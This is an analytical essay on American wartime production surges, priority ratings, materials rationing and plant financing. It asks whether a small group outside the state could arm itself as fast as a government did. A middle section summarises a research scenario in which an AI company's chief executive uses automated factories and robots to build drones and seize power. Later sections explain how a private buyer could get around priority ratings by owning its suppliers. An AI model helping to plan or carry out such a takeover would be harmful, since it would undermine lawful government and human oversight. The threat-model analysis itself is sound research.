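# State command powers behind wartime production surges, and whether a small group could do without them

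## The claim that production surges need the state

A wartime production surge is a steep rise in a country's weapons output within a few years of its entering a war or preparing for one. The largest took place in the United States during the Second World War. The American army had fewer than 200,000 men in 1939, and troops on manoeuvres that year and the next carried broomsticks for rifles and used trucks to represent tanks (Gropman, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, 1996). In 1944 alone, American industry delivered 96,359 aircraft, 30,889 ships and 17,565 tanks, according to *War Production in 1944* (1945), the report of the War Production Board, which directed American war production from January 1942.

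To get such results, governments placed orders and also used command powers, which are legal powers to override private choices about materials, money, plants or labour. Four kinds matter here. Allocation of materials lets a government rank orders, so that suppliers must fill the higher-ranked ones first, and divide scarce metals among users. Guaranteed finance means that the government promises to buy weapons before they are made and pays for the factories to make them. Conversion and requisition means ordering plants to switch from civilian production to weapons, or taking a plant outright, usually with compensation. Direction of labour means ordering people into jobs or forbidding them to leave.

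Private organizations have none of these powers. Some people conclude that a small group trying to overthrow a government could not arm itself at anything like wartime speed until it controlled the government. Whether that follows depends on how fast the surges were and how much of that speed came from the state's command powers.

### Measuring a surge

The simplest measure of growth is the annual multiplier, one year's output divided by the output of the year before. An industry that makes 100 guns one year and 300 the next has a multiplier of 3. The doubling time restates the same growth as the number of months in which output doubles, if it grows at a steady rate:

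doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual multiplier)

The War Production Board valued each year's weapons at their unit costs of August 1943, so that a rise in prices would not pass for a rise in output. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, print the series back to 1940. From 1941 to 1942 output went from $8.5 billion to $31.6 billion, a multiplier of 3.7. The natural logarithm of 3.7 is about 1.31, twelve times the logarithm of 2 is about 8.32, and dividing the one into the other gives a doubling time of a little over six months. The same arithmetic for the other years gives this:

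| Year | Munitions output ($ billion, 1943 unit costs) | Added since the year before ($ billion) | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | | | |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 7.5 months |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 3.7 | 6.3 months |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 24.8 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 4.9 | 1.1 | about 100 months |

Output grew 22-fold in four years, but the very fast growth lasted only two years and had stopped by 1944. Total output in 1944 was still slightly higher than the year before, but it fell steadily during the year, from an annual rate of $63.6 billion in the first quarter to $59.9 billion in the last.

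The $2.8 billion figure for 1940 may cover only July to December. The War Production Board also put munitions output in 1940 at about $500 million a month, which comes to $3 billion over six months and $6 billion over a full year. If the figure does cover only six months, and output in the first half of the year was no higher than in the second, the total for 1940 lies between $2.8 billion and $5.6 billion, and the first multiplier lies between 1.5 and 3.0.

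Other ways of counting output change the early multipliers more than the later ones. The economist Simon Kuznets thought that war plants in early 1943 were only about three quarters as efficient as comparable peacetime plants had been in 1939, and he marked down their output accordingly. His preferred series, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare with the official one, also covers a broader range of war output. Its multiplier for 1943 is 1.7, close to the official 1.8, but its multiplier for 1941 is 4.4, compared with the official 3.0. When the starting quantity is tiny, a small difference in how it is estimated changes the multiplier a lot.

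The same arithmetic makes growth from a small base look fast. American plants built 3 B-29 bombers in 1942, 92 in 1943 and 1,161 in 1944. The 31-fold increase in 1943 added only 89 aircraft. Total munitions output tripled in 1941, adding $5.7 billion of weapons, but grew 1.8-fold in 1943 and added more than four times as much. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find the same pattern in robots today. They estimate that output of humanoid robots, at about 16,000 a year, has been doubling every six months, while output of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, has been doubling every eight years. They think the humanoid rate is probably anomalous, partly because the numbers are so low.

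American munitions output also started small relative to the economy as a whole. Measured in 1939 prices, war output rose from $10 billion in 1941 to $54 billion in 1944, while total national output rose only from $111 billion to $135 billion, so all other output fell by $20 billion. That fall offset a little under half of the increase in war output, and economic growth accounted for the rest. Steel output grew little, from 83 million tons in 1941 to 90 million in 1944. The surge was largely a transfer of steel, plants and people from one use to another. Command powers can bring about such a transfer, but high prices can too, up to a point.

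A workshop that made 100 armed drones last year and 370 this year has matched the growth rate of the best American year, but its output is too small to threaten an army. Sustaining that rate until the quantities are large is harder. A small group that made 1,000 drones in its first year and then multiplied its output by 3.7 each year would need more than five further years to reach a million a year. The United States held that rate for one year, and it started with the world's largest stock of factories.

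### The argument and its gap

Two terms make the claim precise. An outside group is a small group that holds no state office and has no authority over state powers. A private build-up is such a group's production of enough weapons or robots to challenge a state's forces. The argument then runs:

1. The states that multiplied their weapons output within a few years used the four powers to do it.
2. Only a state has those powers.
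3. So an outside group cannot match those rates in a private build-up.

The second premise is right about the law. A rich company can outbid its rivals for steel or pay a supplier to serve it first, but it cannot make refusal a crime. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, the American rationing system for steel, copper and aluminium that became compulsory in July 1943, violators risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A company can use money to approximate some of the state's powers. Guaranteed finance is the easiest, since any buyer with enough cash can promise to buy.

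The conclusion does not follow from the first premise, because states could have used the powers without the growth depending on them. Governments at war do many things at once and spend without much regard to cost. Denain and Rivière compared annual multipliers before and after the demand shock in several wartime cases. The multiplier rose from 1.25 to 2.8 for American fighter aircraft, from 2.57 to 4.47 for American tanks, and from 1.32 to 1.91 for Soviet tanks. This comparison is fairer than the raw multiplier because it accounts for growth already under way, which was considerable for American tanks. But it does not separate the effects of demand, money and compulsion. Denain and Rivière warn that wartime cases are unusual, because a government can use its authority to redirect whole industries.

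There are three ways to read the part that the powers played, and each has different consequences for an outside group.

The strongest version of the claim is that nothing like the surge would have happened without the state's command powers. Most histories of the American mobilisation lean this way, at least about planning. Landon-Lane and Rockoff trace the view to Eliot Janeway's 1951 history, in which he credited the Controlled Materials Plan with having "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". William McNeill, in his survey of war and economy over a thousand years, wrote that the United States had in effect scheduled its whole economy the way a factory schedules an assembly line. If they are right, a group outside the state will stay small unless it finds a substitute for these powers or gets the use of them from someone who holds them.

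A more moderate reading is that the powers added speed. Without them, weapons orders would still have drawn firms into production, but later or less completely. The British economist Lionel Robbins thought private industry could not have responded quickly and single-mindedly enough to do the job in time. In a war, finishing late may be as bad as not finishing at all. On this reading, a group outside the state would build up more slowly, and the practical question is whether others would leave it alone for the extra years.

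On the weakest reading of the claim, state powers merely accompanied growth that had other causes. Gropman gives this reading some support by denying that American output was a miracle, given the country's raw materials, transport, large skilled workforce and two oceans to keep bombers away. The country also had spare labour, with five million Americans still unemployed at the end of 1941. The first agency to study mobilisation dates from August 1939 and the final supervisory one from May 1943, after the year of fastest growth. This is evidence against the finished administrative machinery as the cause, but much weaker evidence against command as such, since officials were already ranking orders in 1941.

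Landon-Lane and Rockoff go further and compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush, with firms rushing to supply munitions once they saw what the government would pay. Their timing tests suggest that the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to have done much. Yet they also write that the government's willingness to finance munitions production "created and sustained the boom". They therefore treat materials planning as close to incidental and public money as close to indispensable. Because state powers can differ this much in importance, each of the four needs to be assessed separately.

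On this last reading, an outside group with enough money, plants and workers would face no legal barrier to fast production itself. It would still have to find the money and escape the police.

### A build-out without the state

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a scenario that contradicts the claim. Writing for Forethought, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, they ask how a few people might seize a country with the help of AI systems more capable than the best human experts. One of their routes is a "rapid, secret build-out of military force". Someone gains exclusive access to AI that is very good at military research, uses it to design and make weapons, and overthrows the government with them. This route does not require the state's own forces to have adopted any AI.

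The scenario begins with research labour. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company could have computing power of around 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computation as a person to do the same work, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Because the copies never stop working, they would equal some 5 million to 50 billion human workers. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide, across all fields. Davidson and colleagues infer that one AI project could put more thinking into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. This inference depends on the upper part of the range of worker estimates, which they consider more plausible, but the full range spans four orders of magnitude.

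Once AI can also do physical work through robots, a group could design and produce weapons without recruiting human workers, who would be the people most likely to reveal the project.

They name two sorts of people who might try. The first is a head of state or senior officer who abuses military procurement to equip a personal guard, but that person already holds state office and so falls outside the claim. The second, the executive of an AI company with a near monopoly, does test it. In their illustration, the company automates its own research, then other mental work, then physical work. It raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government moves to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

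Davidson and colleagues concede that building a significant force today takes many people a long time, so the authorities would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national military. They also doubt that a chief executive would try to build one directly and in secret, which they call "riskier and less plausible" than first acquiring a dominant industrial base through lawful business and converting it later. They think the company's growth would certainly meet opposition, but that the opposition might be too slow.

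Davidson was even more cautious in an August 2025 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He called corporate coups more speculative than coups by heads of state because they lack precedent, and he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take power. He said this was because weapons have needed soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the law, and because governments buy from several suppliers, which would have to collude. AI could weaken both checks. Asked whether exclusive access to AI might be enough without loyal systems inside the state, he described a cluster of automated factories, perhaps set up as a military research project, making advanced drones or nanobots. He said this scenario depends much more on what superintelligent AI could achieve with fairly little physical infrastructure.

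The force might not have to be large. Davidson and colleagues point out that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967, and 10 overthrew the government of Ghana in 1981. If a few hundred machines could do the same, wartime production multipliers would hardly matter. But those soldiers belonged to the state's own army and won because the rest of it stood aside. In the interview, Davidson said such coups succeed because the plotters persuade other units that the matter is already settled. A company using drones would have to persuade them from outside the army, which would have every reason to treat the drones as an attack.

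The scenario replaces some of the four powers more convincingly than others. Investors and customers supply the finance, and robots replace directed labour. The company needs no legal compulsion to convert factories because it owns them, whereas wartime governments needed powers over factories that belonged to other people. The scenario is weakest on materials, because Davidson and colleagues do not explain how the company would secure the metals, motors and chips for its robots and drones if suppliers refused to sell, or if a government told them to serve someone else first.

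## Priority ratings and the allocation of materials

American officials were ranking orders before the country entered the war. A government agency gave each weapons contract a priority rating, which put it ahead of lower-rated and unrated work. The ratings initially ran from A-1, the highest, to A-10, followed by ten B ratings and ten C ratings.

A tank factory bought its armour plate, engines and bearings from other firms, and those firms bought steel, so a rating that applied only to the factory would have done little good. The main contractor could therefore put a rating on each of its subcontracts. A subcontractor's order to the steel mill would then carry a rank based on the importance of the tank.

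### How the ratings inflated

In practice almost everything was rated A-1. Landon-Lane and Rockoff blame the incentives of the people who assigned the ratings. An official who gave every contract the top rating escaped blame if one of them ran late. Contractors were supposed to give each subcontract the same rating as their own contract, but they too tended to write A-1 on everything. There was no penalty for giving a high rating and no limit on how many anyone could give. Before long an A-1 rating was only a "hunting license", which let a firm look for steel with no assurance of finding any.

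An invented example shows what went wrong. A mill can roll 100 tons of plate this month. A tank factory orders 60 tons, a shipyard 50 and a maker of gun mounts 40, all rated A-1. A toaster company orders another 30 tons but has no rating, so it gets nothing. The three A-1 orders still add up to 150 tons, and the ratings give the mill no way to divide 100 tons among them. If it fills orders as they arrive, the tank factory gets its 60 tons, the shipyard gets 40, and the gun-mount maker gets none, so tanks may be finished before there are guns for them. If it gives each customer two-thirds of its order, the shipyard has 33 tons of plate for a hull that needs 50. Buyers also learn to ask for more than they need, place the same order at several mills, and keep whatever arrives.

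Officials responded in November 1941 by splitting A-1 into ten grades, A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA. In the example, a AAA rating would give the tank factory priority for a week or two, until the shipyard and the gun-mount maker also had AAA ratings.

The War Production Board had the best view of the whole problem, but it had meanwhile lost control of munitions orders. Donald Nelson, a Sears purchasing executive whom Roosevelt put in charge of the Board in January 1942, agreed within a few months that the army and navy could place munitions contracts without its approval. He may have had no choice, since he lacked the staff to examine so many contracts. But the services could now promise the same steel several times over, and by the spring of 1942 it was clear that the priority system needed replacing.

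### Two attempts to ration metal

Nelson's officials first tried the Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer reported its contracts, their ratings and its stocks of raw materials to the War Production Board. The Board then decided how much of each material the firm could buy and what rating it could put on those purchases. This took the power to rate raw materials away from the main contractors, who had done much to inflate the ratings. It also gave the Board, for the first time, the figures it needed to add up national supply and demand.

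It was a disappointment. The list of materials was long and included many chemicals, and the Board was trying to decide what each manufacturer should have. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite a 1949 inside account by David Novick, Melvin Anshen and William Truppner, which attributes the failure to a staff that was too small and had too little time to organise, and to opponents within the Board.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942, covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Its main designer was Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had come to the Board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board. According to the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), a set of instructions for industry, all other materials would stay under the priority system. The army's tanks can show how the new plan worked, with invented quantities:

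1. The tank manufacturer draws up a bill of materials, which lists the metal needed for one tank, including the part that ends up as scrap. It also gives the lead time, the number of months between the delivery of the metal and the acceptance of the tank. Say that each tank needs 40 tons of steel.
2. The War Department multiplies the bill by its schedule. For 1,000 tanks a month it needs 40,000 tons. It adds this to its other programmes and sends the total to the War Production Board. Six other "claimant agencies" do the same, among them the navy, the Maritime Commission and an office that speaks for civilian supply.
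3. The Board compares the seven totals with the metal that it expects the mills to produce. Its Requirements Committee, on which all the agencies sit, divides up the supply, although the final decision belongs to one man, a vice chairman of the Board.
4. The War Department learns that it will get less than it asked for and has to change its plans. If it gives the tank programme 34,000 tons, it can plan for only 850 tanks.
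5. The department divides its metal among its main contractors. Each share comes with an allotment number that identifies the programme and the month, and works as a ration ticket.
6. The tank manufacturer passes parts of its allotment to its subcontractors. The numbers travel with the orders until they reach a mill, which must honour them. The Board can also send a mill a production directive, which specifies the shapes and quantities to roll.
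7. The mills report their shipments, so that the Board can check that no agency has overdrawn its account. Cheating is a crime, with the penalties described earlier.

Makers of standard parts sold small amounts to many customers and could not easily trace each sale to one agency, so the Board gave them their allotments directly.

The fourth step is the important one. Under the ratings, an agency could keep promising 1,000 tanks after the steel had run out, and keep ordering engines and hiring workers for all of them. With an allotment of steel for 850 tanks, it had reason to order only 850 engines, which left engine-making capacity for other buyers. Rationing three metals would therefore also restrain demand for the other things that went into weapons. Officials had worried about excess demand since at least March 1942, when Simon Kuznets warned in a memorandum that the military programme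 as a whole was larger than the economy could carry out.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the plan a retreat from central planning, though historians usually present it as the high point of central planning in America. The Board stopped trying to decide what each factory should have. It divided three metals among seven agencies and left the remaining decisions to the agencies and their contractors, who knew more about their own work.

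The plan was also slow to take effect. It began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory only in July, eight months after the announcement. Eberstadt's papers on it deal almost entirely with staffing, because few people who understood the control of materials were willing to move to Washington full time. Nelson had dismissed Eberstadt in February, before the plan that made him famous was in force.

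### What happened to the steel

The Board's figures for the last quarter of 1943 show the system at work. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reprint them:

| Material, October to December 1943 | Requested by agencies | Supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
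| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27 percent more carbon steel than was available, exaggerating their needs because they expected a cut. The Board gave them 85 percent of what they requested, which was still 1.3 million tons more than the supply, perhaps because it wanted to keep the mills under pressure to produce as much as they could.

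The agencies did not use all the metal allotted to them. They passed only 15.9 million tons of steel on to their main contractors, which was close to what the mills could deliver. For copper and aluminium, they passed on less than the supply. Officials called this "allotment attrition" and found it puzzling and possibly alarming when it first appeared, in the third quarter. Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that metal was no longer very scarce. If it had been, the agencies would have kept better track of their allotments.

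Other figures support them. Copper production peaked in June 1943, before the plan was compulsory, aluminium production in October, and steel production in March 1944. In each case output then fell because orders fell, and the mills had spare capacity. By this account, the shortage that the plan was meant to relieve was mostly over by the time it took effect.

The unused allotments are weaker evidence than the production peaks, though. If the plan had worked as Eberstadt hoped, agencies would have trimmed their programmes to fit the available metal and demand would have fallen to match supply, so ration tickets would have lost much of their value.

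### Did the plan raise output?

Most historians of the mobilisation have thought the plan important. In the army's official history of its economic mobilisation, published in 1959, R. Elberton Smith compared the plan's launch to D-Day. Alan Milward suggested in 1977 that without it there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. William O'Neill, in a general history of 1993, called it critical to the whole war effort. Rockoff took the same view in his 1984 book but has since concluded that it was mistaken.

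The plan had a real problem to solve. In July 1942, shortages of steel plate, valves, turbines and engines forced a cut in the shipbuilding programme, and some assembly lines stopped because they lacked parts. Janeway, whose history did the most to establish the plan's reputation, pointed to the jump in annual output from 1942, before the plan, to 1943, when it was in effect.

But annual totals are too coarse to show the effect of a plan that started mid-year. If output climbs steeply until June and then levels off, the year's total will still be far above the previous year's. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used the War Production Board's monthly index instead. It shows munitions output already at 86 percent of its wartime peak in July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Kuznets's quarterly estimates of real war output rise only 2.3 percent from the second quarter of 1943 to the fourth.

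They then tested for changes in trend. For most kinds of munitions, they calculated the monthly change in output, tried each month as a possible turning point, and identified the one where a lasting shift in the average change best fitted the data. If the plan had sped up production, that month should have fallen around the middle of 1943, with faster growth afterward.

The turning point fell in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor, for every series except combat and motor vehicles. The army could buy trucks straight off civilian production lines, which may be why vehicles show no such jump. Most series had another turning point in late 1943 or in 1944, after which they grew more slowly or declined. A second method, which allows for several turning points, gave the same dates for everything except the miscellaneous category.

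Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943. That was two months before the trial began but three months after the announcement, so manufacturers could in principle have been preparing for it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this unlikely. The Board's reputation was so poor by then that *Business Week* put quotation marks around "final" when it reported the Board's final plan. A firm that expected strict steel rationing in eight months would also have had good reason to hoard steel in the meantime.

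A third test allowed for idle workers, because output is easier to raise when there are still people to hire. In simplified form, the equation was:

monthly growth in output = a + b × ln(number unemployed the month before) + c × plan

Here "plan" equals 1 once the Controlled Materials Plan is in operation and 0 before, so c is the extra monthly growth associated with it. The data run from January 1942 to the month in which each series peaked. Unemployment mattered in every equation. The coefficient c was statistically insignificant in all of them, although it was positive for everything except aircraft.

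A moderate effect could easily produce an insignificant coefficient here, because most series peaked in late 1943, leaving only a few months of data after the plan became compulsory. Landon-Lane and Rockoff accept that the positive signs are weak evidence in the plan's favour, and that the estimates are too imprecise to show how large the effect might have been. They use only the months up to each peak, since including later months would wrongly count the military's cuts, made because it had enough weapons, as effects of the plan.

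The plan might also have saved metal or labour without raising output. Munitions output per ton of steel rose in the second half of 1943, but it had been rising steadily before then. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, which used a great deal of carbon steel, output per hour of labour grew by about 12 percent between July 1943 and its temporary peak a few months later. The plan could have contributed at most that much there, and long production runs of the same ship probably explain most of the gain. Aircraft provide weak evidence for the plan, because for two quarters the office that allocated certain aluminium parts overstated its needs to the Board and did not make the cuts in aircraft schedules that should have followed.

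The historians still have one good reply, which is that the plan may have kept output from collapsing, rather than raised it, as agencies went on ordering more than the country could make. Landon-Lane and Rockoff answer that once a factory has its building, trained workers and sources of raw materials, it can keep up its rate of production as long as orders continue. But they assume a supply of raw materials, which the plan's defenders say the plan secured. The abundance of copper and aluminium by late 1943 is stronger evidence against the historians' reply. The evidence is less clear for carbon steel, which was in the shortest supply of the three metals.

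The timing evidence is strong enough to reject Janeway's account, in which the plan turned a failing effort into a huge output of weapons. Production grew fastest in 1942, under the earlier rating system, which everyone involved considered a mess.

### What the tests leave open

Control over materials may still have mattered. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the effect of one plan, not of the ratings that came before it. Officials issued ratings throughout the steep rise, so there is no period of fast growth without them for comparison. A test based on timing also cannot separate the possible causes of the turning point in January 1942, when the United States had just entered the war, the services were about to place an enormous volume of orders, and the War Production Board had just been created.

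Even inflated ratings probably helped move metal out of civilian use, which was a large part of the task because steel output barely grew. In the invented example, the mill had no way to choose among the A-1 orders from the tank factory, the shipyard and the gun-mount maker, but the ratings did keep the steel away from the toaster company. It is unclear how much of the shift was due to ratings. Limitation orders, which restricted civilian production directly, had the same effect, and so did the government's money, to which Landon-Lane and Rockoff give most of the credit.

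Wartime price controls complicate the comparison with a private buyer. When the government fixes the price of steel, a weapons maker cannot get more of it by paying more, so somebody has to decide who goes without. In an open market, higher prices would have done some of what the ratings did in 1942. Even if a wartime economy with fixed prices could not manage without ratings, a rich company in peacetime might not need them.

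### Rated orders today

The American government can still rank orders under the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 for the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Under Title I, the president can require businesses to accept government contracts for national defence and give them priority, and can allocate scarce materials and services, according to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*.

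The Commerce Department's regulations for using Title I replace the old, longer series of ratings with two, DO and DX. A supplier must put a DO order ahead of any unrated order, and a DX order ahead of both. The Pentagon's two most senior civilians decide which programmes get DX, and they keep the list short. A code after the rating identifies the type of programme but does not affect priority. DO-A1, for example, is a DO order for aircraft, and it has the same priority as any other DO order.

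As in 1941, the rating moves down the supply chain, but a company with a DO order must now put the same rating on its orders for the parts and materials it needs to fill that order. It cannot raise a subcontract to DX or use the rating to buy things for its other customers. When two orders of the same rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. A company that wilfully breaks the rules faces the same maximum penalties as under the Controlled Materials Plan.

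Ratings are harder to inflate than they were in 1941 because there are so few ranks and one office controls the top one. But ratings still can't make up for a shortage. If the holders of a hundred DO orders all need the same castings and the foundry can make enough for only sixty, the regulations determine which forty wait. Officials would then have to use the power to allocate, or pay for another foundry.

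Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Congress has also let the Act lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a client advisory from the law firm Haynes Boone, explained that during the 2025 lapse agencies could not issue new rated contracts under the Act or add ratings to existing unrated ones. They could argually still place rated orders under contracts that already carried a rating, according to the advisory.

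Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026, and later to 11 December through a stopgap spending law that the president signed on 2 September (Congressional Record, 2026). A House bill would renew the Act for five years but add conditions that could limit when a president may use Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

The government would keep some of its command powers during a lapse, because other statutes, including a section of the Military Selective Service Act, let the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces. George H. W. Bush delegated those powers to his officials in January 1991, during the earlier gap and just before the Gulf War.

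The power to rank orders also does not by itself expand production. The stopgap law that kept the Act in force bars the Pentagon from using the money it provides to start making new items or to raise production rates above the 2026 level, according to the trade publication article *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). While the stopgap lasts, a factory could have a DX order but no funds to speed up production.

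### What a private buyer can do instead

An outside group's simplest substitute for a priority rating is to offer a higher price, which will often move it up the queue if the supplier has the goods and is free to sell them. If the supplier is short of capacity, the group can pay months in advance to finance extra machines. It can go further with a take-or-pay contract, which commits it to pay for a fixed quantity every year whether or not it takes delivery. The supplier can then borrow against that commitment to build a new production line. The group can also buy the supplier and set the production schedule itself.

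In ordinary times these methods may be enough, partly because small weapons need little metal. A million drones with two kilograms of metal each would need 2,000 tonnes, and American mills supplied about 7,000 times as much carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943. A group making drones would be more likely to run short of motors, magnets, batteries and chips, for which there may be few suppliers and long queues. Money helps there too, but slowly, because new production lines have to be built first.

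A rated order takes priority over most of these arrangements. The supplier has to put it first however much a private buyer has offered, and may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. Prepaying does not help the private buyer, because the supplier is still legally required to fill the rated order first. Suing does not help much either, because the Act protects companies from damages for failures that result from complying with it. According to the Congressional Research Service, that protection is in one of the few sections of the Act that do not expire with the rest.

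Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late because military work for the Vietnam War had taken precedence, and a jury awarded it more than $24 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the award, holding that the Defense Production Act could excuse the delays even where officials had pressed the company informally and issued no formal rating.

Buying the supplier offers better protection. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a rated order for something it makes only for its own use, provided it has sold none in the past two years. A firm that made motors only for itself could therefore keep them, but one that bought a motor factory with existing customers would at first have to accept rated orders up to the quantity the factory had recently been selling. The exemption also would not cover the copper wire and magnets the factory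 bought from others, unless the group owned those suppliers as well. This lends some support to the scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a company spends years building its own industrial base before it turns to weapons.

A priority rating is attached to a purchase, so officials who wanted to use ratings to keep motors from a private build-up would have to order the same motors for a defence programme of their own. Otherwise they would have to use the allocation power and give a public reason for doing so. American ratings do not bind factories in other countries. Until officials notice what a buyer is doing, the buyer competes for materials on much the same terms as any other company with money.

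## Guaranteed orders and public money for factories

In the summer of 1940 the American government had money for weapons but could hardly find companies to take it. In June, Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 military aircraft. Seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

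### Why companies would not build

A company that built a factory for military orders had to recover the cost before the orders stopped, and nobody knew when that would be while the country was still at peace. Tax rules made the problem worse, because a firm could normally deduct only about 5 percent of a building's cost from its taxable income each year. If the orders ended after two years, the firm would have deducted only a tenth of the cost and would own a factory without enough work. Congress had also just cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12 percent to 8 percent.

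Many executives remembered that the government had abruptly cancelled its contracts after the First World War. Others disliked Roosevelt. In an October 1940 *Fortune* survey, which the Future of Freedom Foundation cites, 77 percent of executives had reservations about rearmament work because they thought the administration was hostile to business. Eugene Grace, the head of Bethlehem Steel, accepted that the war effort would need more steel plants but would not spend his stockholders' money on plants with "no commercial value".

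The aircraft companies were happy to build for Britain and France, which placed large orders. By February 1941 the two countries had also committed $123 million to extend plants and speed up production, and had roughly quadrupled American capacity for aircraft engines. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits their money with bringing forward the peak of American aircraft output by as much as a year. Neither country had legal power over American manufacturers, so this is good evidence that money can expand an arms industry without compulsion. But they were lawful buyers, they needed Washington's permission to buy the newest models, and by the end of 1940 Britain was running out of dollars.

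Curtiss-Wright turned down the American government's first large offer. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government bank dating from the Depression, proposed to lend the company the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati. The company would keep the plant and repay the loan only out of engine sales, at $800 an engine. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* attributes the refusal partly to fear that orders would stop and partly to the profit cap, because adding the repayments to the price of each engine would have inflated the company's apparent profit. The cap is the more convincing reason, because Curtiss-Wright would have risked little of its own money.

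### How the government came to own the plants

Officials still hoped that private investors would pay for most of the expansion. In October 1940 Congress replaced the profit cap with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off approved defence plants over five years instead of about twenty. Officials also devised the Emergency Plant Facilities contract, under which a company borrowed from a bank to build a plant and the government repaid the cost in sixty monthly instalments.

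The contract was clumsy. Repayments could not start until the plant was finished and the government had certified it, so a bank had to lend without knowing whether officials would approve the investment. The government also had to hold enough money to pay off the whole debt while paying interest on it. Officials approved only $342 million of plant this way, according to White (1949) in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*. But as Allen (1944) points out in *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities*, the contract established the lasting principle that the government should pay for a factory separately rather than through the price of the weapons made there.

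Clifford Durr, a lawyer at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, proposed a simpler arrangement in which the government would own the plants it paid for and lease them to companies that knew how to run them. The corporation set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, to do this in August 1940. By February 1941 federal agencies had put almost ten times as much into new aircraft plant as private investors had.

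White puts total spending on industrial plant during the war at about $25 billion, two-thirds of it directly from the government. In the First World War, the government directly paid for about a tenth. Its full share was larger, because it had often paid indirectly, through the price of shells and guns, for factories that the contractors kept.

### One factory from request to shopping mall

The Dodge-Chicago works, which made engines for the B-29 bomber, was the largest plant sponsored by the Army Air Forces and is an example of how the system worked.

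A sponsor, in this case the air forces, told the Defense Plant Corporation what to build and who should run it. In a typical case, the War Department telephoned its applications in the morning, the lawyers drafted a contract that day, and the company had money the next day. The sponsor usually signed a "take-out agreement", in which it paid part of the cost at once and promised the rest if Congress later appropriated the money. Sponsors could therefore start more plants than their budgets allowed.

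Chrysler's Dodge division built the plant after Pearl Harbor. The plant and its tools cost $173 million, and it had 6.4 million square feet of floor space, about as much as the whole American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941. It had its own forge and foundry, according to PBS's *Jones and Associates*, so it could take in metal and turn out finished engines.

Chrysler ran the plant as a tenant. The corporation leased some plants for a dollar a year and charged rent on others, and White gives the terms of its first lease, with the car maker Packard. The corporation bought $8 million of machinery so that Packard could make Rolls-Royce aircraft engines for the United States. Britain paid another $16 million for its own two-thirds of the output. Packard paid $1,500 in rent for each engine it delivered to the American government and could include that sum in its price, so the War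 Department was in effect paying for the machines through the engines. At full capacity the American share came to about 267 engines a month:

$8,000,000 ÷ $1,500 = 5,333 engines, or about 20 months of deliveries

If orders had stopped after a year at that rate, Packard would have paid $4.8 million in rent and owed nothing more. The government would have been left with the machinery and $3.2 million still to recover.

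Packard could also buy the machinery for its original cost plus 4 percent interest a year, minus either 10 percent depreciation a year or the rent already paid, whichever left the higher price. After three years, with simple interest, Packard would have had to pay $6.56 million even if its rent had already covered the machinery's entire $8 million cost. Under the loan it rejected, Curtiss-Wright would have owned its plant once engine sales had repaid the debt.

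The Chicago plant made about 18,000 engines, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Chrysler did not keep the plant after the war, and the government leased it to Preston Tucker. His new car company built about fifty cars there before it collapsed. Ford made aircraft engines there during the Korean War, and the plant became a shopping mall in 1965.

Other plants were also hard to sell. By September 1947 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had sold or handed over for disposal $5.1 billion of industrial property, of which the government had sold about $2.1 billion. The companies that refused to build in 1940 had judged the post-war market for war factories fairly well.

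### Who carried which risk

Under the lease, the government took the risk that nobody would want the factory after the war, and the company kept the risk of running it badly. Other arrangements divided these risks differently.

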